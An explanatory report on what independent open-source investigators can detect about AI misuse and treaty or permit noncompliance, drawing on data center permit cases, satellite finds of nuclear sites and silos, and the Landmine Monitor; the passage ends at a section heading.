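# What independent open-source investigators can detect about AI misuse and developer noncompliance

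## What open-source investigators do and how to judge their findings

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is investigation using material that anyone may lawfully see or buy, such as satellite images, permits, court files, trade records, company documents, and social media posts. The term is unrelated to open-source software. Governments have long done this work, and people outside government increasingly do it too. These outside investigators have no privileged access to what they study, and they cannot search a building or compel anyone to hand over a document. Some of them now investigate AI, looking for data centers that run generators without permits, chips that reach countries under export controls, apps that make sexual images of real people, and gaps between what AI developers publicly promise and what they do.

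### The people and their sources

Open-source investigators include reporters, campaigners, university researchers, companies that sell data, and volunteers. *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence* (Ashdown, 2022) points out that the same label covers someone studying Google Earth alone in a bedroom after work and an international team of academics, journalists and former military imagery analysts. In *Understanding Nuclear Threats*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2023) notes that US intelligence agencies require security clearances and formal peer review, while outsiders can join from anywhere, review one another's work informally and by choice, and move faster.

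Aerial and satellite images are probably open-source investigators' best-known source. Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, flew a drone with a thermal camera over DataOne, a partly built AI data center in Vineland, New Jersey, and could see which of its gas generators were hot. It published the story in August 2026 as *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*. Other groups use satellite images to estimate how much computing power a data center holds.

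Permits are often more useful. Virtually all data centers keep backup diesel generators, which often need a state permit, so investigators can use lists of air permits to find data centers, including some that nobody has announced. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes this method among others. But a permit contains only the information the regulator required. Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, ran into this problem when it looked at 14 large Amazon data centers near the Columbia River. OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026) explains that the permits limit pollution from routine maintenance, about 12 hours of running a year, but do not list how much the centers could pollute beyond that.

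Open-source investigators can draw on trade records, social media, app stores and court records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that governments use customs data to track the key components of large computing facilities across borders, and outsiders can buy similar records for some countries. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, online sleuths used social media to find the rioters' faces and names. Anyone can search an app store, and Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) describes a search by the group's Tech Transparency Project that found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could make sexualized images of women without their consent. The Paris-based law lecturer Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court rulings in which a party relied on material that an AI system had invented,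 usually fake citations.

Investigators can also use the companies' own documents. Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and the safeguards it will then apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that these frameworks can contain specific commitments the public can check, and that a California law, SB 53, makes developers liable for violating their own frameworks.

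Open-source intelligence is not very new, according to Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi (2025), who reviewed the literature in *The rise of open-source intelligence* and put their conclusions to a panel of 15 security experts. They trace the practice back to Renaissance Venice and to the military staffs of the late 19th century, which began to read foreign newspapers systematically. *The Future of Open Source Intelligence for UK National Security* (Janjeva, Harris and Byrne, 2022) describes how the Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service started listening to Axis propaganda in 1941 and later became part of the CIA. Camera phones and the internet have multiplied the raw material, which some scholars call a revolution. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi reply that this confuses having data with producing intelligence, which still takes subject knowledge, coordination and money.

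On 24 February 2022, analysts at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, watched a traffic jam on Google Maps move from the Russian city of Belgorod towards the Ukrainian border, and correctly concluded that the invasion had begun before this was widely known. The map was free, but recognising the traffic jam as a column of tanks took trained analysts and a tip from a commercial satellite company, as Janjeva and colleagues relate. Google soon switched off live traffic data in Ukraine to protect people there. If open-source investigation is a continuation of older intelligence work, it also shares that work's problems, which Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi list as too much information, unreliable or planted information, and legal and ethical trouble.

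### A monitoring layer beside the others

Several other groups already have some view of what AI companies do. Regulators can inspect and punish, companies disclose what they choose to or what the law requires, and whistleblowers know what happens inside. Independent auditors may become another layer of monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported on a new institute, founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, that calls for outside safety audits of the most advanced models. Open-source investigators count as a monitoring layer only if they catch things these other groups miss or keep quiet about, and do so often enough that companies have to take them into account.

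The idea predates AI. In a text on the disarmament group LASG's website, the physicist Joseph Rotblat defined "societal verification" as monitoring compliance with treaties by non-technological means, with the whole community or broad groups within it taking part.

Open-source investigation appeals to outsiders studying AI because they can do it without anyone's consent. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) found that AI companies held most of the information about how people use their systems, had declined to commit to sharing it with public bodies, and reported incidents only through voluntary programs. Some of that has since changed, but companies still have more information than outsiders, which is why investigators use drones and permit files.

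Open-source information may be weak evidence on its own of whether states are complying with rules on large-scale AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification that states could use to check one another: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. It treats satellite images and open-source information as "merely supplemental", because a determined state could evade them by putting a data center underground or under water, or by spreading the training of a model over many small sites. Open sources might also reveal a forbidden use of AI only after the harm was done.

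Two points soften this verdict. First, Baker and colleagues note that hiding can create witnesses. Few companies know how to build a data center under water, so a state that hires one to escape the satellites exposes itself to that company's employees. A weak detection method can thus push violators into doing something that a stronger method can detect. Second, Baker and colleagues set a very high bar, since a method must work against governments determined to hide, and several of the technologies they rank higher do not exist yet. Many rule-breakers make no great effort to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It concludes that open sources "might be effective against non-covert rulebreakers" but would struggle with the rest, because data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and research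 needs relatively few chips.

Ashdown observes that public analysts mostly choose their own tasks, for reasons ranging from curiosity to politics to money, and that it is unclear to whom they answer. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, answer at least in principle to elected representatives. Because public analysts choose their own tasks, their coverage is bound to be patchy. For example, someone may fly a drone over a noisy site with angry neighbors but not over a quiet one.

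### Four questions to ask of a finding

A headline that a company "broke the rules" combines several claims, and the evidence may be much stronger for some than for others. It helps to ask separately whether the thing happened or exists (detection), who did it (attribution), whether it violated a particular law, permit, treaty or published commitment (breach), and whether anyone acted on the finding.

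Detection was strong in Vineland, where thermal footage showed at least 45 of the site's 62 generators running at the time of the flight. Video is not always this reliable, particularly when the investigator did not shoot it. In June 2025, Iranian state media circulated footage of an Israeli strike on a street in Tajrish, in Tehran. Nobody disputes that the strike took place, and fact-checkers matched the buildings to the location and declared the video genuine. Specialists in detecting AI fakes then found blurring and odd physics that suggested tampering. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions* concludes that a recording may not be authentic even when the event and location are real.

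Attribution is often the hard part, though it was easy in Vineland because DataOne openly operates the site. Cleanview notes that developers hide behind holding companies for as long as they can; Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. A permit in such a company's name shows that someone plans a data center, but not who. Mistakes in attribution also hurt people. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi report that investigators hunting for the Capitol rioters misidentified at least one person, who was publicly harassed as a result.

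Establishing a breach took longer. New Jersey's environmental regulator confirmed to Floodlight that it had issued no permits for the generators and had no applications under review. A former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that DataOne was violating federal law. But the regulator had yet to make a full determination, so in August the finding was only that the generators were running without permits and that an expert considered this illegal. OECD's *AI Data Center in New Jersey Causes Pollution and Violates Environmental Laws* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, nevertheless presents the violation as fact in its title, although the AI-generated summary underneath mentions only accusations.

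On 22 September, less than a month after the article, the state fined DataOne more than $1 million. The state attributes the penalty to its own inspection on 29 July, before Floodlight's drone flight, according to *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility* (Hayes, 2026). The publicity may have sped up the decision, but the dates aren't enough to tell. The state let the generators run for another 45 days after the fine, according to *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal* (Simon, 2026).

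It is easier to tell whether an investigation led to app removals when the investigators give the company a list. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Apple removed 15 apps after the group and Bloomberg News sent it the results of a later search for the same kind of image-making software, and that Google removed seven from its own store. Each company had already removed more than two dozen apps after the January search, but the later search still found more.

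### How often an alarm is right

An investigation can produce a false positive, which reports something that is not there, or a false negative, which misses a real case. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi give an example of a false positive from April 2024, when a social media account with over 500,000 followers presented a satellite image of clouds and their shadows over a desert as craters from Iranian missiles in Israel. An underwater data center that no satellite detects would be a false negative.

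Telling which is which requires ground truth, meaning a reliable later answer from an inspection, a court finding or an admission. Even these can be wrong. Hayes reports that New Jersey's regulator said the generators were not in Vineland when it inspected the site in December 2025, but maintenance logs cited by Floodlight suggest that the first of them was switched on in October. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the inspectors may have missed the generators.

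Suppose, though, that the error rates of a method are known. It is tempting to think that a method which catches 90% of real cases gives alarms that are right about 90% of the time. It does not, because the answer also depends on the base rate, the share of all the cases examined in which the thing sought is really present. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of real cases that the method catches, and *f* for the share of the other cases that it wrongly flags. Then:

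share of alarms that are true = (*b* × *c*) ÷ (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 industrial sites, 10 are undeclared data centers, and a detection method catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared data centers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other sites | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

The method raises about 59 alarms, of which 9, or about 15%, are correct. Ordinary sites outnumber undeclared ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real finds. Catching all 10 undeclared sites would raise the share of correct alarms only to about 17%. Flagging fewer ordinary sites would help more, for instance by checking each alarm against a source prone to different errors, such as permits after satellite images. The numbers are made up, but the difficulty of telling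 sites apart is real. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may not even distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

The base rate also depends on how an investigator chooses cases. Someone who scans a whole state for hidden sites faces numbers something like those in the table. Someone who goes where neighbors have complained for months about a constant hum, as they had in Vineland, starts from much better odds, and the same camera will give far fewer false alarms for each true one. The odds get worse when the whole public joins in. The FBI received a quarter of a million digital tips after the Capitol attack, and these led to hundreds of arrests, according to PolicyEd. Somebody had to sort through all those tips. Dividing arrests by tips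 would not give an accuracy rate, because many tips may have named the same person and a correct tip need not end in an arrest.

### Why famous successes are not a success rate

Writing on OSINT tends to open with a list of triumphs. Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* (2019), for example, reports that outside experts located North Korea's first two nuclear tests years before the North Koreans confirmed the sites, worked out the purpose and size of a secret Iranian facility, and quickly debunked a false claim about a missile test. These achievements show that the methods can work, but not how often, because such a list leaves out the failures. Nobody can count the secret sites that every analyst overlooked. Investigations that find nothing rarely lead to an article, and a wrong call that its author quietly drops may leave no trace. Ashdown thinks the quality of public analysts'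 work probably varies widely, but leaves assessing it to others.

Counts of cases have a related weakness, because they can rise when detection or reporting improves. Charlotin's database of court rulings held 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI. This doesn't show that lawyers' misuse of AI tripled, since some of the rise may come from judges who have learned to look for invented citations, and some from people who now know where to send a case. The count is also a minimum, because, as Charlotin explains in a description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it leaves out the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations on which no court has ruled.

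To calculate an honest success rate, a group would have to record every case it examined before it knew the answer, keep the cases that led nowhere, and recheck a sample of those it had cleared. For some questions, investigators can study a sample instead of collecting striking cases. Researchers used this method to estimate how many sexualized images were made by Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. For secret facilities, there is usually no complete list to sample from.

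## Nuclear sites in satellite images: finds and false alarms

In 1999 an American company launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite able to pick out objects about a meter across. Until then, mostly governments had images that sharp. Researchers who study nuclear weapons were among the first people outside government to buy them, since enrichment plants and missile silos are large, take years to build and stand in places the researchers cannot visit. In a few cases, inspectors or governments later showed whether these researchers were right.

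### Natanz, 2002

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities near the towns of Arak and Natanz. It described the Natanz facility as a plant for making reactor fuel.

The group gave only rough locations. The Institute for Science and International Security, a small research organization in Washington, used them to search the archive of the satellite company DigitalGlobe and found an image of Natanz taken on 16 September. The buildings did not fit the opposition's description. In December, *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2002) concluded that a fuel plant was unlikely and that Natanz was probably a uranium enrichment plant using gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs.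 The image had thus confirmed that something was there and corrected the tip. Albright and Hinderstein also drew on confidential sources, so the work was not purely open-source.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, wanted to inspect the site, but Iran postponed the visit more than once. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) reports that when senior officials visited on 21 February 2003, they saw about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant and parts for another 1,000. The officials also learned that the machines contained no uranium. Satellite images could not have shown any of this because the equipment was under a roof.

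Albright and Hinderstein also estimated how much the finished plant could produce. The two main underground halls covered about 60,000 square meters in total. Allowing roughly one square meter per centrifuge, and some room for error, they put the capacity at about 50,000 machines. If each machine produced up to 5 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, the plant could produce up to 250,000 units a year. About 10,000 units would be enough for the highly enriched uranium in three bombs a year.

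They called this a rough estimate, and it was an upper limit. By the time of the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had installed about 16,000 centrifuges in the halls, most of them an early model with a capacity of around one unit a year or less. The halls may well have had room for 50,000, but their size was a poor guide to what Iran would put in them. Estimating computing power from the size of a data center poses the same problem.

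Finding Natanz did not show that Iran had broken any rule. Under its agreement with the IAEA at the time, Iran did not have to open a new facility to inspectors until six months before bringing in nuclear material. The Carnegie Endowment (2003), a think tank, pointed out that May that keeping the site secret did not violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if no material had yet gone through the centrifuges. Inspections and questioning revealed a breach. During 2003 the IAEA established that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it, and had used some of it to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop. Iran had moved its centrifuge work from there to Natanz, according to NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*.

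It is still unclear who found Natanz. The opposition group credits its own network inside Iran. But in a 2006 New Yorker article by Connie Bruck, an adviser to the exiled son of Iran's last shah said that the information came from a friendly government, which had offered it to more than one opposition group. Other writers have named Israel as the source. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, argued the same year that the group did not deserve credit for the discovery because US intelligence had already been watching the site. If any of these rival accounts is right, a government detected the site first, and the outsiders contributed by correctly identifying the plant and making the evidence public.

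### China's missile silos, 2021

The Chinese case is a better test of what outsiders can find without a tip, because the analysts began with a known construction pattern. In 2019 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, found new silos at a missile training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. The builders worked under temporary shelters, which by early 2021 included large inflatable domes like those over indoor tennis courts. If China was building silos elsewhere, it might be using the same kind of dome.

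Decker Eveleth, then a college student working with Lewis at the Middlebury Institute, searched for them. Choosing the right images mattered as much as knowing what to look for. A single high-resolution image covered only about 30 square miles, while the field he found near the city of Yumen spread over about 700. So he used images from the company Planet, whose satellites photographed the area almost daily at a resolution of about 3 meters, which was too coarse to show a silo's details but sharp enough to show a dome.

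In June 2021 the Middlebury team disclosed about 120 construction sites. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, gave several reasons for thinking they were silos for intercontinental missiles:

- The shelters matched those at Jilantai, where parts for silos had been lying in the open.
- Some images showed a circular pit before the shelter went up.
- Trenches, presumably for communications cables, ran from possible launch control centers to ten sites each.
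- The sites stood about 3 km apart.

Matt Korda, also at the Federation of American Scientists, then searched Xinjiang's deserts for the same clues and found another field near Hami, according to the New York Times article *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China*. The headline figure of about 110 silos there was partly a projection. The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten* reported domes over only 14 sites and preparations at 19 more. In August, a US Air Force research institute disclosed a third field, near Ordos. By September, Kristensen and Korda (2021) put the total at nearly 300, including a few silos elsewhere.

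Some people thought the analysts had found a wind farm, and there was some evidence for this. In *China Ballistic Missiles and Nuclear Arms Thread*, a defense forum thread, a user called Godzilla pointed out that the Yumen sites fell into clusters of about 50 and 70, which could be two 200-megawatt wind farms. Developers were planning a huge wind power base in the same region. Turbines there had rotors about 165 meters across. A rule of thumb is to place turbines 15 rotor widths apart, which would be about 2.5 km, not far from the spacing in the images.

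Spacing alone could not distinguish silos from wind turbines, so the analysts needed a feature that only the silos had. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, published later in 2021, describes a place where structures stood in a similar pattern. Sharper images showed that these were wind turbine sites, which were much smaller and had no domes. At Yumen, builders had by then removed the shelters from at least 29 sites. The shelters had covered what looked like a silo hatch on a raised mound, with small buildings beside it and a road wide enough for a missile transporter to turn. The same features had appeared at Jilantai, where a satellite image had also shown what looked like a crew loading a missile.

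Pearls and Irritations' *The mirage of China’s offensive nuclear strategy* still favors the theory that the sites are wind turbine foundations, partly on the grounds that they are too close together for silos, which it says generally need to be 10 km apart. Closely packed silos are easier to attack, so the spacing is some evidence against an ordinary silo field. But the wind farm theory does not explain the hatches, and the layout resembles a 1970s American plan to move a few missiles among many shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know which to hit.

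Lewis leaned strongly towards thinking that China was playing the same shell game, while Eveleth was neutral. Kristensen and Korda doubted it, since one large field would have been enough. They could not tell from the images how many silos China meant to fill.

US officials soon gave the finds some support. After the Hami disclosure, the US military's Strategic Command tweeted that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along", as quoted in Newser's *Satellites spot new silo field for nuclear missiles in China*. In its 2023 report on China, the Pentagon counted at least 300 new silos in three fields and judged that China had loaded some of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD’s New China Report Details CCP’s Growing Military Arsenal*. In the report released in December 2025, the Pentagon said China had probably loaded more than 100. Korda (2026), in *The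 Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team has not found enough evidence in commercial images to corroborate this, and suggests that the Pentagon may be relying on spies or intercepted communications.

This is good evidence that the silos exist, though weaker than an inspection. The Pentagon has much better satellites than Planet's, but it also has an interest in drawing attention to Chinese weapons. Chinese sources have been less helpful. In July 2021 the editor of the state-owned Global Times urged Beijing to neither confirm nor deny the reports (*WashPost-quoted researcher amateur to say suspected silos are for DF-41*, Global Times, 2021). Five years later a military engineer said on Chinese state television that his unit had built positions for missiles. His description pointed to silos for the older DF-5 missile, according to RT (2026), a Russian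 state broadcaster relaying the South China Morning Post. The three new fields appear to be for a different type, so he was not clearly talking about them.

The analysts got some details wrong. Lewis and Eveleth first said that construction at Yumen began after February 2021, but when they rechecked older images they found that it had begun in March 2020, so outsiders had missed the field for more than a year. They also thought the silos were probably for DF-41 missiles, but the Pentagon now believes China has loaded them with DF-31-class missiles. The Global Times editor had called Lewis an amateur for suggesting the DF-41, arguing that there was no point in putting a solid-fueled, road-mobile missile in a silo. If the Pentagon is right, his argument was wrong too, because DF-31-class missiles are also solid-fueled and road-mobile.

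A satellite image of a silo lid also cannot show that the lid opens. The Pentagon's latest report says that corruption in Chinese military procurement led to malfunctioning silo lids.

No treaty explicitly forbade the silos. Kristensen and Korda argued that the build-up contradicted the spirit of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. But they acknowledged that the treaty's text does not prohibit a nuclear power from enlarging its arsenal.

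### Lavizan-3, 2015

In February 2015, while Iran was negotiating over its nuclear program with the United States and other powers, the group that had announced Natanz held another press conference in Washington. It said that Iran was secretly enriching uranium underground at Lavizan-3, a site on the edge of Tehran. It showed satellite images of the compound and a photograph of a massive door, which it said protected the underground halls against radiation leaks.

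Within days, people searching online found the same photograph on the website of an Iranian company that sells safes and vault doors. Lewis and his colleagues then reported in Foreign Policy that the compound belonged to Matiran, a company that produces secure documents such as national identity cards. This would explain the tight security at a building in a Tehran suburb. In satellite images, they found no sign of the enrichment plant that the group had described.

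This was a failure of detection, because the compound existed but the evidence that it contained anything nuclear was not genuine. The debunkers had not proved that the site had no nuclear use, since a state could hide a small laboratory beneath an identity card factory, and only an inspection could rule that out. But without the door as evidence, there was little left to investigate.

The opposition group's claims are worth checking because it was right about Natanz, but that record is not a reason to believe them without checking. In 2002 independent analysts looked at the Natanz site and found a large, fortified complex that made sense as an enrichment plant, even though the group had misdescribed it. In 2015, when analysts checked another of the group's claims in the same way, the evidence pointed to an ordinary business. In both cases the group wanted to discredit the Iranian government.

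### Three thousand warheads, 2011

Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, spent about three years with his students studying the tunnels where China's missile forces hide and move their weapons. They translated Chinese military documents, watched television programs, read blogs and studied satellite images. Their 363-page study described a network about 3,000 miles long, a figure that had already appeared in Chinese media, and suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Most outside estimates at the time were in the low hundreds. Pentagon officials read the study, and The Washington Post reported on it in November 2011.

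The tunnels exist, but their length does not show how many warheads there are, because long tunnels are compatible with a small arsenal as well as a large one. A country with few missiles has an especially strong reason to hide them, since an enemy might hope to destroy them all at once. It may also dig far more tunnel than it needs so that nobody knows where the missiles are.

Plutonium sets a tighter limit. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated at the time that China had about 1.8 metric tons of it for weapons. That would be enough for about 450 warheads at 4 kg each, a common working assumption. The estimate was uncertain, but the true amount would have had to be six or seven times larger for Karber's figure of 3,000 warheads to be possible.

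Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced the number through Chinese blogs to an internet post from the mid-1990s. People had copied this one unreliable source, which might have made it look as if several sources agreed.

Karber replied that he did not know how many warheads China had, and that the arms control experts criticizing him did not know either. He had a point about the experts' confidence. A decade later the silo fields surprised many of them, as Eveleth and Panda (2026) discuss in the podcast *Why the Experts Missed China's Nuclear Expansion*. But the experts' uncertainty did not make Karber's own number plausible. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that even after years of rapid growth, China now has about 600 warheads, a fifth of the number Karber suggested for 2011.

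The figure of 600 is also an estimate, because nobody outside China has counted the warheads. The Pentagon's estimate, in the low 600s through 2024, is similar, but the two are not fully independent because outside analysts use the Pentagon's reports as a source. Still, 600 would have to be too low by a factor of five for the 3,000 figure to be right. Karber's study found real tunnels but drew a bad inference from them about the number of warheads.

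### North Korea's "undeclared" bases, 2018

In June 2018 Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un signed a statement in Singapore committing North Korea to work towards "complete denuclearization" of the Korean peninsula. That November, Joseph Bermudez, Victor Cha and Lisa Collins of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a study of a North Korean missile base at Sakkanmol, near the border with South Korea. They said they had located 13 of an estimated 20 undeclared North Korean missile bases. The New York Times reported the study under a headline suggesting "a great deception".

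Hardly anyone disputed the images, but critics objected to the words "undeclared" and "deception". The Singapore statement contained no list of bases, no duty to provide one and no promise to close any. A spokesman for South Korea's president said that North Korea had never promised to dismantle the base, and that South Korean and US intelligence already knew about it. Trump said the sites were nothing new. Leon Sigal, a longtime specialist on North Korea, called the newspaper's story misleading on the website 38 North. He and other critics noted that the main satellite image dated from March, before the June summit, so it could hardly show North Korea breaking an agreement made there.

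The evidence did support a story about North Korea continuing to defy the UN, but not one about it deceiving Trump. UN Security Council resolutions had for years ordered North Korea to stop all activity related to ballistic missiles, and maintaining missile bases was hard to reconcile with that. It was also useful for the public to know how much a full declaration would have to cover, since one would be an obvious early step in any serious disarmament deal. The mistake was in the legal interpretation, not the detection. The think tank's word "undeclared" had made that mistake easy, because a reader would naturally assume that someone had asked for a declaration.

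### What inspectors can add

The IAEA uses the same kinds of public material as outside investigators, but it can compare that material with information they do not have. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information: what a country reports about its own nuclear program, what the agency collects through inspections and other fieldwork, and everything else, including open sources and information from other countries. Analysts look for contradictions between the streams. If a scientific paper describes an experiment that a country never mentioned, or a satellite image shows a building missing from a declared site plan, the agency can ask the country to explain.

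Much of the open-source work is routine. An internal database called the Open Source Information System searches the web for terms related to nuclear technology and twice a day adds news reports, journal articles, company announcements and social media posts. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. An analyst responsible for that country then confirms or discards the item and corrects wrong tags, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. The agency also buys commercial satellite images, which help inspectors decide where to go and what to look at there.

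These methods became more important after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, which for decades had concentrated on the nuclear sites that countries declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that this older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. Many countries have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and makes it easier to visit suspicious places. Intelligence agencies can also send the IAEA tips. Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger system, though some violations may have gone undetected.

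In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly accused Iran of storing nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Commercial satellite images showed containers leaving the site, which was suspicious but could have had an innocent explanation. IAEA inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, for which Iran gave no explanation that the agency considered credible. Unlike the images, the samples provided physical evidence of nuclear material at a site Iran had not declared, though they could not show everything that had been stored there.

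Without access to a site, the IAEA is in much the same position as other outside observers. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009, and the IAEA has since followed the country's nuclear program largely through satellite images. Even with skilled analysts and years of earlier inspections to draw on, it reports steam, vehicles and new buildings but warns that it cannot confirm what is happening inside.

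Inspection results could also be used to measure how often outside analysts are right. Nobody appears to have published a study that does this across a representative set of nuclear sites, so there is no reliable figure. One would be hard to produce because the IAEA keeps most of what it learns confidential, and inspectors tend to visit declared sites and places that have already aroused suspicion.

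## The Landmine Monitor: a treaty watched by campaigners

Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes near. They must also destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. They report on their own progress every year and can ask one another for explanations. But the treaty has no permanent body to check their answers and no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors, even though antipersonnel mines are far easier to hide than missile silos.

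The International Campaign to Ban Landmines took on that job. Six organizations, including Human Rights Watch, had founded the campaign in 1992, and it shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for helping to bring about the treaty. In June 1998, before the treaty came into force, it set up the Landmine Monitor, which has published a report every year since 1999. The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes the project as the treaty's "de facto monitoring regime" but stresses that it is not a formal inspection system. The researchers work mostly from public information, and they make some field trips but stay out of war zones.

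### A year of research

The editors spent January to October 2025 updating country profiles and drafting the 2025 edition. More than a dozen researchers helped them with more than 30 countries. The network had over 100 researchers in the early 2000s, and because it has shrunk, the editors now have to follow many countries from a distance. They still track 197 states, of which 166 belonged to the treaty when the report came out.

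Their work on South Korea, which has never joined the treaty, shows the method. In 2012 the country's foreign ministry answered a Monitor questionnaire and disclosed that a Korean company had made 4,000 antipersonnel mines the year before. In later years a Korean peace group, World Without War, filed official information requests, and the defense ministry replied that no company had produced mines from 2020 to 2023. In 2025 the ministry did not reply. By then the group had told the Monitor that a Korean company had displayed at an arms fair mines that are fired from artillery, and that a procurement budget scheduled mass production for 2030–2031. The Monitor now lists South Korea among four countries outside the treaty that appear to be actively producing or developing mines.

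Researchers studying a treaty member can start with its government's annual report, but in recent years only about half the members have filed one in any given year. In March 2025 the treaty's compliance committee wrote to remind all 164 members why reporting matters, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025). Tuvalu still had not sent its first report, due in August 2012. Some of the missing reports would have contained little, since only 114 of the 166 members still had obligations to fulfil, according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. Others would have mattered a great deal. Ukraine, which had last declared a stock of nearly 3.4 million mines, had not filed its latest report as of June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026).

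A committee of five member organizations, the lead editors and the campaign's staff review the text before publication, and the editors invite governments to send corrections. The Monitor had once estimated that China, which is outside the treaty, held 110 million antipersonnel mines. In 2014 China corrected this, telling the Monitor that it had "less than" five million. Nobody outside China can check this figure, and the editors do not know whether China counted every mine in a container or only the container.

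The Monitor's estimate for all non-members together has fallen from about 160 million mines in 1999 to perhaps less than 50 million now. If the 1999 total included the 110 million for China, the revision of China's figure accounts for nearly all of the fall, and the totals are weak evidence of how many mines non-members destroyed.

### Rockets in Izium

Russia occupied the Ukrainian city of Izium from April to September 2022. During those months, rockets scattered PFM mines, small plastic devices that explode under pressure, in and around the city. Russia and Ukraine both had PFM mines in stock, so finding them did not show who had fired them.

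Human Rights Watch sent researchers soon after Ukraine retook the city. In three weeks they interviewed over 100 people, including victims, doctors and Ukrainian deminers. In January 2023 they reported that rockets had carried the mines into areas near Russian military facilities, and that the mines had caused at least 11 civilian casualties. The targets suggested that Ukraine had fired the rockets, since Russia had little reason to fire mines at its own positions.

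A more direct clue came from photographs of rocket remains, posted in May 2023 by someone clearing explosives in the region. Markings on the remains identified a type of Uragan rocket that carries 312 mines and is built only to scatter them. Somebody had written the Ukrainian word for "from" on one warhead section, followed by a word linked to an organization in Kyiv. Human Rights Watch found the same warhead section, with the same handwriting, in a photograph posted in August 2022, apparently by the head of a Kyiv organization that had donated to the war effort. The inscription looks like a donor's message to the Russians.

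A UN commission of inquiry had also concluded, in March 2023, that Ukrainian forces had likely used such mines in Izium. That conclusion is stronger corroboration than the Monitor's own, because the Monitor and Human Rights Watch overlap in personnel. Mark Hiznay represents Human Rights Watch on the Monitor's review committee and is one of the editors responsible for the chapter on the ban.

Ukraine's foreign ministry promised in January 2023 to study the findings. In June 2024 and June 2025, Ukraine told other treaty members that it was complying and still investigating. A year later, Human Rights Watch told them that it had still not heard of any result.

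The evidence of Ukrainian use since 2024 is more scattered. Much of it comes from social media, where soldiers on both sides have posted videos of homemade mines, some of them 3D-printed, for dropping from drones. The Monitor could not verify where these mines landed. In one place it lists Ukraine among the states whose new use of mines it has "identified", but elsewhere it reports only "increasing indications". *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025), from a separate monitoring group, Mine Action Review, treats Ukraine's use as a fact and calls it a grave breach.

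### The Thai–Cambodian border

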